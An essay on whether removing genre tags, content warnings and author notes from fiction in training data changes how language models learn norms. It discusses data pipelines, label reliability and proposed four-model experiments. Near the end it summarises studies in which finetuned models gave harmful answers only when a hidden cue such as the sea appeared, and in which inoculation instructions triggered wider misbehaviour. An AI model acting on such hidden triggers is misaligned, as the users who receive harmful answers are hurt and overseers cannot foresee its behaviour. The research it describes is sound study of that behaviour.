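# Does Stripping Framing and Content Warnings from Fiction Change What Language Models Learn About Norms?

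## What the question asks and how it could be tested

Large language models learn from text that includes fiction depicting cruelty, crime or abuse. Human readers usually get some notice of what they are about to read, such as a genre label, a content warning or a note from the author. Models are often trained on the story alone. It is an empirical question, though a difficult one to define precisely, whether the missing notice changes what a model learns about right and wrong and how it then behaves.

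In an invented example, a man called Daniel narrates a short story on a fan-fiction archive. He says he took his wife Anna's bank card and car keys for her own good. She has become so clumsy lately, he says, and the house is peaceful now that her sister has stopped calling. He regrets nothing, and in the last line he locks the front door. The story is preceded by the tags "psychological horror", "domestic abuse" and "unreliable narrator", and by a note: "Daniel is an abuser. Please don't take his side of it for mine." A program that gathers training text keeps the story but drops the tags and the note.

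Framing is whatever an author or publisher says about a text from outside the story, and stripping removes it while leaving the story unchanged. Daniel's story also has in-story cues, signs within the narrative that show it is fiction or how an act is meant to be judged: Anna's "clumsiness", the silent sister, the locked door. Literary theorists have long argued over which features of prose mark it as fiction, and Roland and So (2026) note in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that Ann Banfield called these features "signposts". Stripping leaves all these cues in place, so a careful reader would understand what kind of person Daniel is within a page, even without the tags. Other transgressive fiction (fiction depicting conduct that breaks widely held moral or legal norms) is harder to interpret. If Daniel's story were told as a tender romance with a happy ending, the author's note might be the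 only sign that anyone disapproved.

### How a story enters a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called its parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, produces a base model. In this stage, a program works through billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

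Framing enters this process simply as more text to the left. With the tags in place, the model learns to estimate

p(next token | framing, story so far),

and after stripping it learns

p(next token | story so far).

In the second case, working out what kind of story this is still improves the model's predictions, but the model has to rely entirely on cues within the story. Pretraining applies no moral judgment to the text, so correctly predicting Daniel's excuses lowers the model's error just as correctly predicting the author's note does.

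Predicting stories well requires some understanding of the people in them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model at the AI company Anthropic. In the prompt, a woman named Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which required some representation of what David wanted. The paper calls such a learned character a persona.

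Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the answers they prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one of the personas the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are broadly right, Daniel is among the personas that post-training selects from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and the paper found that vectors extracted early in pretraining could still steer the model after post-training. The study covered traits in general and involved no labelled fiction, but its finding makes it plausible that an effect of stripping could outlast post-training.

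### Three things "learning norms" can mean

Norm knowledge is a model's ability to say what people approve or condemn. To test it, one might ask the model whether a man may keep his wife's bank card to stop her leaving. Character prediction is a different skill, which one might test by giving the model the first half of another chapter by Daniel and comparing the probabilities it assigns to an apology and to another excuse. Default conduct is how the model behaves when nothing in the prompt asks for a story or a character. To test that, one might write to the model as a user whose girlfriend wants to spend the weekend at her sister's and who would rather she didn't, then see whether it suggests talking to her or making sure the car is unavailable.

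Training on Daniel's story could change any one of these without changing the others. If the tags are kept, the model might learn that stories tagged "domestic abuse" and "unreliable narrator" tend to contain excuses and no apology, and so get better at predicting what Daniel says. But if it had already learned from news reports and advice columns that confiscating a bank card is abusive, its answer to the moral question and its advice to the boyfriend would stay the same.

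If the tags are removed and the training text contains many such stories, the model's conduct could drift while its knowledge of norms stays the same. It might still condemn Daniel's behaviour when asked about it outright, because the question resembles an advice column. But a message from a man laying out his reasonable worries resembles the opening of a Daniel story, and the model's advice to him might lean slightly Daniel's way. Knowledge of norms could also change on its own. If the training text explains only in authors' notes that checking a spouse's mileage is a form of control, stripping the notes would keep the model from learning that fact without making its advice any worse.

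Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan grew, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic text. Up to a share of 20%, they also produced more of it. Whether the forum posts seemed to help or harm the models would therefore have depended on which of the two was measured.

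Character prediction is hard to measure in a finished assistant. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that leading models play characters less faithfully the less moral the character is, and that the decline is disproportionately large in heavily safety-trained models. An assistant that writes Daniel unconvincingly may therefore still be able to predict what someone like him would do. Neither experiment varied the framing of stories, and forum abuse is very different from a novel with an abusive narrator. But the experiments do show that a result on one of the three measures cannot substitute for results on the other two.

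### Four models

A direct test would train four models, identical except in their treatment of one set of stories:

- **True labels:** each story appears with its own framing.
- **No labels:** the same stories appear stripped.
- **Shuffled labels:** each story appears with framing taken at random from another.
- **No stories:** the stories are absent.

| Comparison | What a difference would isolate |
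|---|---|
| True labels and no labels | The whole effect of stripping, whatever its cause |
| True labels and shuffled labels | The value of having the right label on the right story |
| Shuffled labels and no labels | The effect of label text as such, including any confusion from wrong labels |
| No labels and no stories | What the bare stories teach |
| True labels and no stories | Whether keeping labelled stories is better or worse than leaving them out |

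The shuffled model is included because an author's note is itself a small piece of moral commentary. A model trained on a hundred thousand notes deploring abuse might learn something from the notes alone, whichever stories they sat above. The first comparison in the table could not separate this effect from that of the notes helping the model interpret the stories. Shuffling the labels among the stories keeps their full text but removes the match between each label and its story.

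Shuffling has to break the match between labels and texts. If labels move only among stories, the label "fiction" remains true of every story, so testing the genre label requires swaps with nonfiction. If most of the stories carry an abuse warning, most shuffled warnings will still be correct by chance.

An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows why such a control is needed. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (gave it a short further round of training) on synthetic stories in which characters argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. In one dataset, the future-minded characters had ties to elite universities and their opponents to less prestigious ones. In a control dataset, the universities were assigned at random. When asked to choose between charities, the original model picked the future-focused one 16.3% of the time. This rose to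 71.8% after training on the matched dataset, but also to 69.2% after training on the random one, so nearly all of the rise came from training on the stories, whichever universities the characters had. On open-ended questions, the match made a large difference. The random dataset raised the model's rate only from 25.2% to 27.5%, while the matched one raised it to 54.8%. University ties differ from content warnings, and nobody in these stories does anything terrible, but a study of labels would also risk mistaking the effect of training on the stories for the effect of the labels.

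For the model trained without stories, researchers can either replace the stories with other text or use less text overall. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Each copy was trained on two billion words, one entirely from Wikipedia and the other with novels replacing 500 million of the Wikipedia words. This keeps the quantity of text equal, but any difference between the models might come from the missing encyclopedia articles. Li and colleagues instead held the clean text constant and let the total grow from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so their models differ in how much text they were trained on. A careful study would probably use both designs.

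All four models need testing twice, as base models and again after the same post-training. The 4chan experiment is the best argument for doing both. On a standard set of prompts, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100, the base model with 10% forum data scored 49.5 and the one without forum data scored 41.4. After both went through direct preference optimization, a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, the order reversed, with the forum-data model scoring 27.5 and the other 38.9. Li and colleagues attribute this to the forum-data model's more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can more easily suppress. Stories could have a different effect, but a study that tested only base models would risk getting the direction of the effect wrong for the assistant people use.

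A base model has no settled assistant character, so researchers testing its default conduct usually show it sample dialogues first. Marks and colleagues cite an early prompt that contained fourteen of them.

### The nearest experiments

No published study has made this four-way comparison for transgressive fiction or any other kind. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes mostly from studies that removed stories without changing labels, or added labels to text that was not fiction.

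The closest study on removal is an older one, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, leaving out one kind of source at a time. Books and web pages helped the models' general performance most and also contributed most to toxic output. But "books" here includes nonfiction, and "toxicity" means profanity, insults and threats, so a character like Daniel, who never raises his voice, would score as low in toxicity.

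The BERT experiment did isolate the effect of novels, but it tested word prediction rather than moral judgment. On novels that neither model had seen, the model trained partly on fiction correctly predicted 66% of hidden words, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia model. The gains were clearest in passages where characters talk, touch or read each other's intentions. In a much larger Norwegian project, reported in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) gave a seven-billion-parameter model further training on 117,319 fiction books. Its average score across 28 tasks fell by 1.4%, while its writing became more varied. The tasks covered skills such as translation and reading comprehension, and one tested social bias, but none tested knowledge of what people condemn.

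### What a controlled test demands

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could be used to test this question. Researchers choose test items that capture the behaviour of interest, find the training documents that might be causing it, then alter those documents and repeat that part of pretraining. For Daniel, the test items would be questions about coercion and requests like the boyfriend's. The documents would be stories of domestic abuse, and researchers would delete or swap their framing.

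Much of the recipe's value comes from keeping other training conditions fixed. The altered run starts from the same saved model and optimizer state (the training algorithm's memory of its recent adjustments), and it sees the other documents in the same order. Results still vary between runs. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated an identical stretch of training on unaltered data, accuracy on selected science questions averaged 78.0% for their seven-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three runs. Variation that large would hide a label effect of two or three points, so each of the four models has to be trained several times. Nadkarni and colleagues also tracked items that the intervention should not affect. In a study of labels, these could be questions about tax fraud or arithmetic. If those answers shifted too, the labels would be doing something other than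 teaching norms about abuse.

Small edits to training documents can change a model's behaviour. In one study, swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in both model sizes tested. This is encouraging because deleting a few tags is also a small edit. It also isolates the effect of framing much better than removing whole documents, which changes word frequencies and subject matter as well.

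Their experiments on facts were less encouraging. They removed documents in which the two halves of a fact appeared together, such as "Paris" and "France", from the stretch of training just before the model learned it. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above what guessing the most common answer would achieve. One explanation they offer is that the model had already partly learned the facts from earlier text. A label study that began halfway through pretraining would have the same problem, since the model would already have read many stories with and without warnings. Finding no effect would therefore be weak evidence that labels don't matter. The interventions also lasted only 150 or 500 training steps, early in pretraining, when a model is still learning simple facts such as capital cities. Norms about coercive control probably take longer to learn.

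That points to training from scratch, which takes more computing. Each of the small 4chan models took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or at most 192 chip-hours, so training four models in five copies each would take less than 4,000. For a model with seven billion parameters, de la Rosa and colleagues report 50,000 chip-hours of training from scratch on a different chip. At that rate, the same twenty runs would take about a million chip-hours, while further training of an existing model would take about 150,000. A university laboratory could train the small models, but they may answer moral questions too poorly for any difference to show. At every size, the true-labels model needs stories whose original tags and notes have survived alongside the text.

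## How fiction enters training data and loses its labels

Fiction reaches language models mainly as books and web pages. These two sources lose their labels at different points, and some stories never had reliable labels.

### Novels

BookCorpus, the best-documented collection of novels, was used to train OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT built it in the mid-2010s for a system that matched films with the books they were based on. They downloaded 11,038 free books from Smashwords, a website for self-published ebooks. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) later found only 7,185 different books among the files. The collection holds about 985 million words, nearly all of them fiction. Romance accounts for 26% of the files, fantasy for 14% and horror for 4%.

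The original download program is gone, but later imitations list links to free ebooks, fetch each file and convert it to plain text, without keeping the shop page or its tags. BookCorpus kept the genre only as the name of the folder that held each book. A second version lost the genre too, because it combined all the books into two huge files with one sentence per line.

One of the novels, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, opens with a notice that restricts it to adults and mentions explicit sex, drug use and violence. The training data included this notice because it was part of the ebook, but left out the book's Smashwords tags "alpha male" and "submissive female", which describe the relationship. Other books may have lost their notices, since Bandy and Vincent found signs that someone had removed some of the opening and closing matter from the files. Some of it remains, including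 a sentence telling readers without their own copy to buy one, which appears 788 times.

Later collections are larger. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found about 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, a third of them fiction. That third alone is roughly eight times the number of distinct books in BookCorpus. The Pile, the public collection that Longpre and colleagues used, includes a newer BookCorpus of nearly 18,000 books. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) report in *Datasheet for the Pile* that the Pile's makers removed all non-textual data, including metadata, from every source, a routine cleaning step that amounts to stripping when the text is a novel.

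### A fan-fiction archive and its labels

The richest labels are on fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing characters and worlds. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) downloaded almost everything public on Archive of Our Own (AO3) up to August 2021 for *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*. They collected 7.9 million works with 58 billion words, about sixty times as much text as BookCorpus. The free-speech organisation FIRE says the archive now has more than 16.7 million works.

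Some of this text has reached model developers. AO3 discovered that its stories were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train models such as ChatGPT, and in December 2022 it asked Common Crawl to stop collecting them. AO3 cannot withdraw the copies already made. *The Pile* (2021) explains that its dataset left out fan fiction because other text was easier to obtain.

AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) sets out the archive's labelling rules. Every work must be rated General Audiences, Teen and Up, Mature, Explicit or Not Rated. Readers see a notice about adult content before opening a work with any of the last three ratings. Authors must also warn of underage sex, rape, graphic violence and the death of a major character, unless they select "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings". An author might select this to avoid giving away a death, and readers should then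 expect that any of the four may occur. Authors can add a summary, notes and tags in their own words, but the archive enforces only the required warnings.

Daniel's story would need no warning under these rules. It has no sex or gore, and nobody dies, so "No Archive Warnings Apply" would be an accurate label. The tags "domestic abuse" and "unreliable narrator" would be the author's choice. The required warnings also describe events without indicating whether the author deplores or enjoys them. In Daniel's case only the note indicates that, so a training set that kept AO3's official labels and dropped the notes would lose most of the framing that bears on norms.

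### What survives extraction

Wiegmann and colleagues saved complete web pages and used a parser built for their structure to extract the chapters and metadata separately. This keeps the labels, but apart from the story text, so anyone who exports only the chapters loses the labels even though the story's wording is unchanged. Partly out of legal caution, the researchers released identification numbers and download tools instead of the stories. Another laboratory would have to download the text again, and AO3 does not exempt researchers from its limits on bulk downloading.

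A parser for the whole web must handle pages of every design, so it might keep an AO3 tag list as plain text above the story or discard it along with the menus.

| Framing | Where it sits | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop tags | The shop's web page | Lost when a program fetches only the ebook |
| Genre | The shop's web page | Survived in one version of BookCorpus as a folder name |
| Age notice in a novel | The opening pages of the ebook | Survives unless cleaning removes the opening pages |
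| AO3 rating, warnings and tags | Separate parts of the story's web page | Kept by a parser built for the site; uncertain with a general one |
| AO3 author's note | The story's web page, outside the narrative | Also depends on the parser |

Preparing scanned books and other PDFs for training can also remove labels. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared text for Beam, a large model with downloadable weights. After converting PDFs to text, its software removed each page's headers and footers. It also left out pages that a classifier marked as having little information, such as indexes and mostly decorative pages. This filtering could easily remove a content warning printed alone on a page.

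Even a label that survives can be missing from most of a novel's training sequences. Beam's pretraining text came in sequences of 16,384 tokens. The files in BookCorpus average about 89,000 words. A file of that length would fill around seven sequences, and a warning on the first page would appear only in the first. The model would in effect train on stripped text for the rest of the book. This is less of a problem for fan fiction, because half of the works in Wiegmann and colleagues' dataset run to about 3,000 words or fewer. A study of labels would do better to start with fan fiction, or to repeat the label at the top of every sequence.

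### How far the labels can be trusted

In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program could assign AO3's warning for graphic violence from the story alone. Writers had put that warning on 571,525 works. The researchers drew three samples, each with 10,000 works that carried the warning and 10,000 marked "No Archive Warnings Apply". One sample was random, one left out little-read works, and one left out works with fewer than ten tags, on the assumption that writers who tag thoroughly also warn more reliably. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 90% of each sample and tested them on the remaining 10%.

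The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's warnings that match the author's) with recall (the share of the author's warnings that the program finds). A perfect score is 1. The best classifier was the oldest method, a support vector machine that registered which words and word pairs occurred anywhere in a story. It scored between 0.86 and 0.89. BERT scored about 0.79 and Longformer, a related model for longer texts, about 0.86. BERT scored lower partly because it processed only the first 512 tokens of each story. The typical violent story in the random sample had nearly 7,000 words, so in many stories the violence probably came after the cutoff.

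The words that counted most towards a warning included "blood", "dead", "kill" and "screams", and "kiss" counted most against. So a model trained on bare text has many cues for recognizing gore, but Daniel's story contains none of those words. The scores also overstate how well the method would work on the whole archive, because half of the test stories were violent, compared with about 13% of the archive. If the best classifier made errors at the same rates across the archive as in the random sample, about half of its warnings would be wrong.

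The labels that fiction writers gave their works, which served as the correct answers, also have faults. Wolska and colleagues found missing warnings, needless ones and works that carried both "Graphic Depictions of Violence" and "No Archive Warnings Apply". Some of this follows from AO3's rules. The archive lets writers use those two labels together and gives precedence to the specific warning. Its warnings mean only that a work "may contain" something, and staff never make a writer remove one. If a required warning is missing and the writer does not act, staff add the label for works whose writers chose not to warn, so the record still doesn't show what the story contains. Tags can also describe a chapter that the writer planned but never wrote.

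A missing warning is even harder to interpret. Wiegmann and colleagues estimate that authors put warnings on about half of the works, though the counts in their table come closer to 40%. The other works may contain nothing that calls for a warning, or their authors may not have bothered to add one. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), which pairs 306,111 AO3 works with records of who read them, takes every missing warning to mean that the work has no such content. That assumption may be good enough for recommending stories, but in a training experiment it would mislabel an unknown number of works as needing no warning.

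Generating new labels to replace lost ones doesn't yet work well for anything subtler than gore or sex. In their larger study, Wiegmann and colleagues derived 36 kinds of warning from university guidelines and matched AO3's free-form tags to them. The best classifier found 40% of the warnings that authors had given, for an overall F1 of 0.52. The score was 0.30 when averaged over the 36 kinds, which gives rare warnings the same weight as common ones. The classifiers reached about 0.88 on pornography and no more than about 0.2 on the rarest warnings, many of which concern discrimination. These were 2023 baselines, and current language models would presumably do better.

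Better models will not fully remove the difficulty, because people disagree about what needs a warning. For *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) collected 4,135 five-sentence passages from AO3 by searching for words linked to eight warnings, such as death, racism and abduction. Three people judged each passage for one of the warnings. All three wanted a warning on 9% of the passages, and they split on another 37%. Their agreement averaged 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For abduction, one reader wanted a warning on 47% of passages and the other two on 20% each.

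The classifiers in that study also did worse on passages where the readers disagreed. The passages that all the classifiers got wrong include one about a man named Ramsay who toys with a woman by "giving and taking anything she found comfort in". One reader in three thought it needed a violence warning. This passage is the closest thing to Daniel in any of these datasets, and its label would depend heavily on who applied it.

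### Removal before labelling

A developer has to decide whether to keep a disturbing story before deciding what to do with its label. Sometimes a website's settings determine which stories are collected. Bandy and Vincent found 411,826 books in the public listings on Smashwords, although the site reported more than 565,000. They suspect the gap comes from a default filter that hides adult erotica, and nothing suggests that the makers of BookCorpus switched it off.

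In other cases the choice was deliberate. The Pile excludes Literotica, a site for short erotic fiction, although the data had already been downloaded and processed. The paper gives three reasons. Because fan fiction was also excluded, Literotica would have been the only source of short fiction, which might have biased the model. It also needed more investigation than the other sources had received, and it contained a good deal of stereotyping, including racial fetishes.

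In 2026, Reflection AI reported filtering harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining text. The company divides that text into five categories, none of which is fiction: English web pages (about 35%), code (about 35%), science and mathematics (24%), web pages in other languages (5%), and "other" (less than 1%). Any stories would mostly have come in with the web pages. Removing duplicates and low-quality text cut the general English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. All of AO3 as it stood in 2021, perhaps 80 billion tokens, would be little more than 1% of what remained.

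The quality filter could easily reject well-written transgressive fiction because its subject is unpleasant. Reflection AI tested its classifier on a small set of deliberately hard cases, which included well-written documents on taboo subjects. The classifier scored 0.91 on the whole set, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Two widely used open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52. A dark but accomplished story might therefore pass one developer's filter and be removed by another's.

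Safety filters also give conflicting results. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such tools, includes a sentence that all four pretraining filters it examined kept. Two guard models, which screen the inputs or outputs of a finished assistant, classified the same sentence as unsafe, and a third labeled it controversial sexual content. The people who reviewed the sentences saw drawbacks to removal too, such as the loss of health information. The audit tested single sentences, and a filter applied to a whole story has more context but also more chances to flag something objectionable.

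Framing could even make a story more likely to be filtered out. The note above Daniel's story uses the word "abuser", which Daniel would never use. A crude filter that treats depicting abuse as endorsing it might therefore reject the labelled story and pass the bare one. The labelled stories that reach a model would then be milder on average than the unlabelled ones, and a study that compared the two without controlling for this could mistake an effect of the filter for an effect of the labels. Removing all such material would not necessarily produce a better-behaved assistant either, as the experiment with 4chan posts showed.

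### What novels added to BERT

When fiction does get into training data, it changes what a model can predict. Roland and So compared two BERT models, one trained only on Wikipedia and one trained partly on novels newly collected from Smashwords. The model trained partly on novels did much better on unseen novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia-only model did slightly better, correctly predicting 65% of hidden words against 63%. But even there, the other model was consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she" and "him", verbs such as "know" and "want", and words for possibilities, such as "could" and "would". It was worse on proper names, with "michelle" and "ronnie" among its five weakest words. Roland and So conclude that novels help a model keep track of a person through a text, since understanding a pronoun requires remembering whom it refers to.

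They also had each model generate sentences. The Wikipedia model produced election dates and hockey results. About half of the other model's fifty sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought.

Training on novels helped most with passages of unseen fiction where characters interact, and nearly all of the top fifty passages came at a turning point, such as a fight, a sexual climax or a first meeting. In one, from the romance *The Courage to Love*, Sean clenches his jaw at a woman's hospital bedside, and she takes it as a sign that he wants to argue about leaving her. Roland and So read the gesture as his earlier aggression turning into protectiveness.

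Daniel would describe himself as protective too. A model that predicts such scenes well has learned how a character's face signals his intentions, and perhaps how romances reward men like Sean. It may or may not have learned to approve of such men. Roland and So did not ask either model for a moral judgment, and their experiment does not show whether a tag such as "alpha male" above the text would have changed what the model learned.

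## Three answers and the points on which they part

There are three main answers to whether a tag such as "domestic abuse" changes what a model learns from Daniel's story. The first is that the tag matters because it lets the model associate Daniel's conduct with text tagged that way and keep it out of other contexts. The second is that the tag matters little, either because the model can recognize the kind of story without it or because the model absorbs the conduct with or without the tag. The third is that a model learns characters of every sort in pretraining, and post-training determines which one it plays when it replies to the user. On this view, the tag matters only if it changes which character the model plays.

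The people who come closest to holding these views were mostly writing about other questions, such as how to get honest research out of a predictive model or why AI assistants behave like people. Applying their arguments to cruel fiction takes some reconstruction.

### Tying conduct to a marked context

The argument that framing matters has four premises:

- A base model predicts text from whatever comes before it, so it can learn to make an act likely after one kind of opening and unlikely after another.
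- Labels distinguish dark fiction from other text better than wording alone does.
- During training the model comes to rely on that difference, so that Daniel's conduct becomes likely after the label and stays unlikely elsewhere.
- People who ask an assistant for help don't put content warnings above their messages.

If all four hold, the boyfriend who would rather his girlfriend stayed home gets an answer that draws on advice columns and hardly at all on Daniel.

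*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model as predicting what a "camera" will show. The camera is the whole procedure that turns the world into training text, including the scraping and filtering. A prompt is then an observation, and the model infers what sort of situation would have produced it.

Their worry about fiction was the reverse of the worry about Daniel. They wanted a model to produce real safety research and feared it would produce a parody, since "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could equally be the title of an April Fools' post. One of their remedies was to attach the date and web address to every training document. A developer could then ask for a text from a particular serious website, which makes a parody less likely.

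Hubinger and colleagues also saw a weakness in the idea. A web address in the training data is only one more observation, and someone could have faked it or got it wrong. A model trained on many wrong labels has reason to discount the right ones. They therefore want developers to commit to using only genuine metadata in training. AO3's labels would fall well short of that, because some warnings are missing and some pairs of labels contradict each other.

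If a data collection program removes every tag, horror stories and advice columns all arrive without one, so a missing tag carries no information. A missing tag is evidence that a text is not dark fiction only if the program keeps the tags. The main benefit of tagging Daniel's story would therefore be in how the model handles untagged text.

Roger Dearnaley proposes a more ambitious scheme in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (2023), responding to experiments in which researchers marked good and bad passages during pretraining. He would have classifiers tag individual sentences for deceit, criminality and other conduct, and tag whole documents as fiction or research. When the trained model writes, the developer prevents it from producing the unwanted tags. Dearnaley wants a fiction tag because invention that would be a worrying error in a high-stakes setting is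 creativity in a story. His sentence tags would recur throughout a novel, whereas a content warning appears once at the front.

Some evidence suggests that models do learn in this conditional way. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that a consistent pattern in finetuning data, such as a repeated phrase, can lead a model to learn a behaviour only for contexts with that pattern. The models in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language* (2025) were pretrained on documents with web addresses above them, and later responded to both real and made-up addresses in prompts. If the effect depends on repetition, AO3's standard tags should work better than authors' notes, because the tags recur word for word across thousands of stories. That would be unfortunate, since Daniel's author condemns him in the note.

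### The argument in numbers

The case for framing can take the form of a mixture. A frame here is a kind of text the model might be in the middle of, such as dark fiction or an advice column. The probability of an act, given a prompt, is then

p(act | prompt) = sum over frames of p(act | prompt, frame) × p(frame | prompt).

The first factor is how common the act is within a frame. The second, which labels affect, is how likely the prompt makes that frame.

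In an invented example with only two frames, dark fiction supplies 10% of the training passages in which a couple quarrels, and everything else supplies the other 90%. The quarrel leads to a violent act in 60% of the dark fiction passages and 2% of the others. A model with perfectly calibrated predictions is then given the opening of a quarrel with no label above it.

If the training text had no labels and the opening gives no other clue, the model has to assume a 10% chance of dark fiction:

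0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%.

If every dark story in training had a label, a missing label would rule out dark fiction, and the prediction would fall to 2%. If 30% of the dark stories had lost their labels, unlabelled text would contain 3 parts dark fiction to 90 parts everything else. The chance that an unlabelled text is dark fiction would then be 3/93, or 3.2%, and the prediction would be 3.9%, with half of that figure coming from the unlabelled dark stories.

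Wording can provide much of the same information as a label. If the opening reads like a letter to an advice column, and the chance of dark fiction is therefore only 0.5%, a model trained without labels predicts 2.3%.

| Training text | What the prompt is like | Chance of dark fiction | Predicted violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | No other cues | 10% | 7.8% |
| Perfect labels | No label | 0% | 2.0% |
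| 30% of dark stories lack their label | No label, no other cues | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| No labels | Wording typical of ordinary text | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| No labels | Wording typical of dark fiction | 30% | 19.4% |

The last row should worry developers most. Each percentage point of probability that a prompt belongs to dark fiction adds 0.58 points to the predicted violence, so labels help most when an innocent message sounds like the start of a grim story. Perfect labels would lower the prediction for that message from 19.4% to 2%. If 30% of the labels were missing, it would still be 8.6%, assuming that a story's wording doesn't affect whether it loses its label.

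Labels don't remove violence from the model's predictions, however. Under perfect labelling, the predicted chance of violence is 60% for a prompt that carries the label, and the average over all prompts is still 7.8%. The higher chance on labelled prompts is useful to a novelist who wants a convincing villain. It is also a hazard, because anyone can type a label, and some people will do so by accident. For example, a helpline that writes "domestic abuse" into its chatbot's instructions might make them look a little like the tags above Daniel's story.

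Deleting the dark stories would also lower the prediction for unlabelled prompts to 2%. Perfect labels lower it just as much, and the model can still predict what Daniel would say.

A model that assigns a high probability to a fictional quarrel turning violent may be predicting the genre accurately. That probability is evidence about the assistant's default behavior only if the assistant's replies are drawn from the same distribution as the model's predictions about fiction.

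### Why the story itself might be enough

One can accept most of this picture and still argue that labels are redundant, because a model can work out what kind of text a long story is from its thousands of words. A label at the top helps with the first few sentences, but after that it mostly repeats what the model could have inferred. If ordinary requests also look unlike fiction, the model will keep the two apart without labels. In the table row for this case, wording alone lowers the prediction to 2.3%, and perfect labels would lower it by another 0.3 points.

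Dearnaley concedes that one might expect a model to learn distinctions such as fiction and research for itself, and he recommends the tags mainly to make those distinctions clearer and harder to override. Hubinger and colleagues' predictive account also supports that expectation, since a model that infers the situation behind a text should often be able to infer that the text is a story.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that content alone can serve as the marker. After finetuning on unlabelled recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish, models gave harmful answers to questions about the sea and none to matched questions that didn't involve it. But it is much easier to tell whether a recipe contains fish than whether the author thinks Daniel is an abuser, and finetuning on recipes is very different from pretraining on novels.

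The redundancy argument is strongest for a horror novel full of blood. There are two places where it looks weaker.

Prompt length matters because the stories in the training set are long, but a message to an assistant may be only two sentences. A model could recognize Daniel by the end of page one, but that doesn't help the boyfriend if his own message is too short to distinguish from that page. The formula uses p(frame | prompt), so the cues have to be in the prompt as well as in the stories. Unlike a model trained on stripped text, a model trained with reliable labels can use the absence of a label as a cue when the wording is ambiguous.

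A label may convey the author's attitude as well as the genre. If Daniel's story were a tender romance, the text would make its genre clear but not its author's disapproval. "Dark fiction" combines several frames, so the redundancy argument can hold for the distinction between fiction and nonfiction but fail for the distinction between a warning and an endorsement.

### Why a label might not contain what follows it

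Another possibility is that the model learns the conduct in general even if labels add plenty of information. This argument is about how training changes a network, so it would apply even to a story that nobody could interpret without its label.

Every training step adjusts parameters that the model uses for many kinds of text. Training that makes Daniel's excuses more probable after his tags will probably strengthen whatever the model already uses to represent plausible excuses for controlling someone, and much of that is also active when there are no tags. To confine the change to labelled text, the model has to learn to make it depend on the label, which may be thousands of tokens back. An ideal predictor would learn this dependence perfectly, but real networks may learn it only partly.

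Absorption changes the first factor in the mixture. Suppose the labels are perfect but the model separates the two frames only halfway, so each rate lies midway between its true value and the overall average of 7.8%. The model then predicts 33.9% for labelled quarrels and 4.9% for unlabelled ones, even though the missing label rules out dark fiction. If the model doesn't separate the frames at all, it predicts 7.8% for both kinds of quarrel, and the labels have no effect.

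Labels matter little both if they are redundant and if the model absorbs a story's content regardless of them, but the practical implications are nearly opposite. If labels are redundant, stripping them is harmless because the model treats fiction as fiction without them. If the model absorbs the content regardless, the stories do the same harm with or without labels, and a developer who cares about that harm should consider leaving the stories out.

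Absorption has some experimental support, though it is hard to find anyone who defends it as a general thesis about fiction. The most suggestive result comes from inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction to training examples of bad behaviour so that the behaviour looks acceptable or requested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could later trigger wider misbehaviour, and so could a similarly worded instruction with the opposite meaning. If content warnings worked the same way, the model would learn to associate their wording with Daniel without learning that they mean "please don't take his side". The warnings would then partly confine the conduct to contexts that resemble warnings, rather than to stories.

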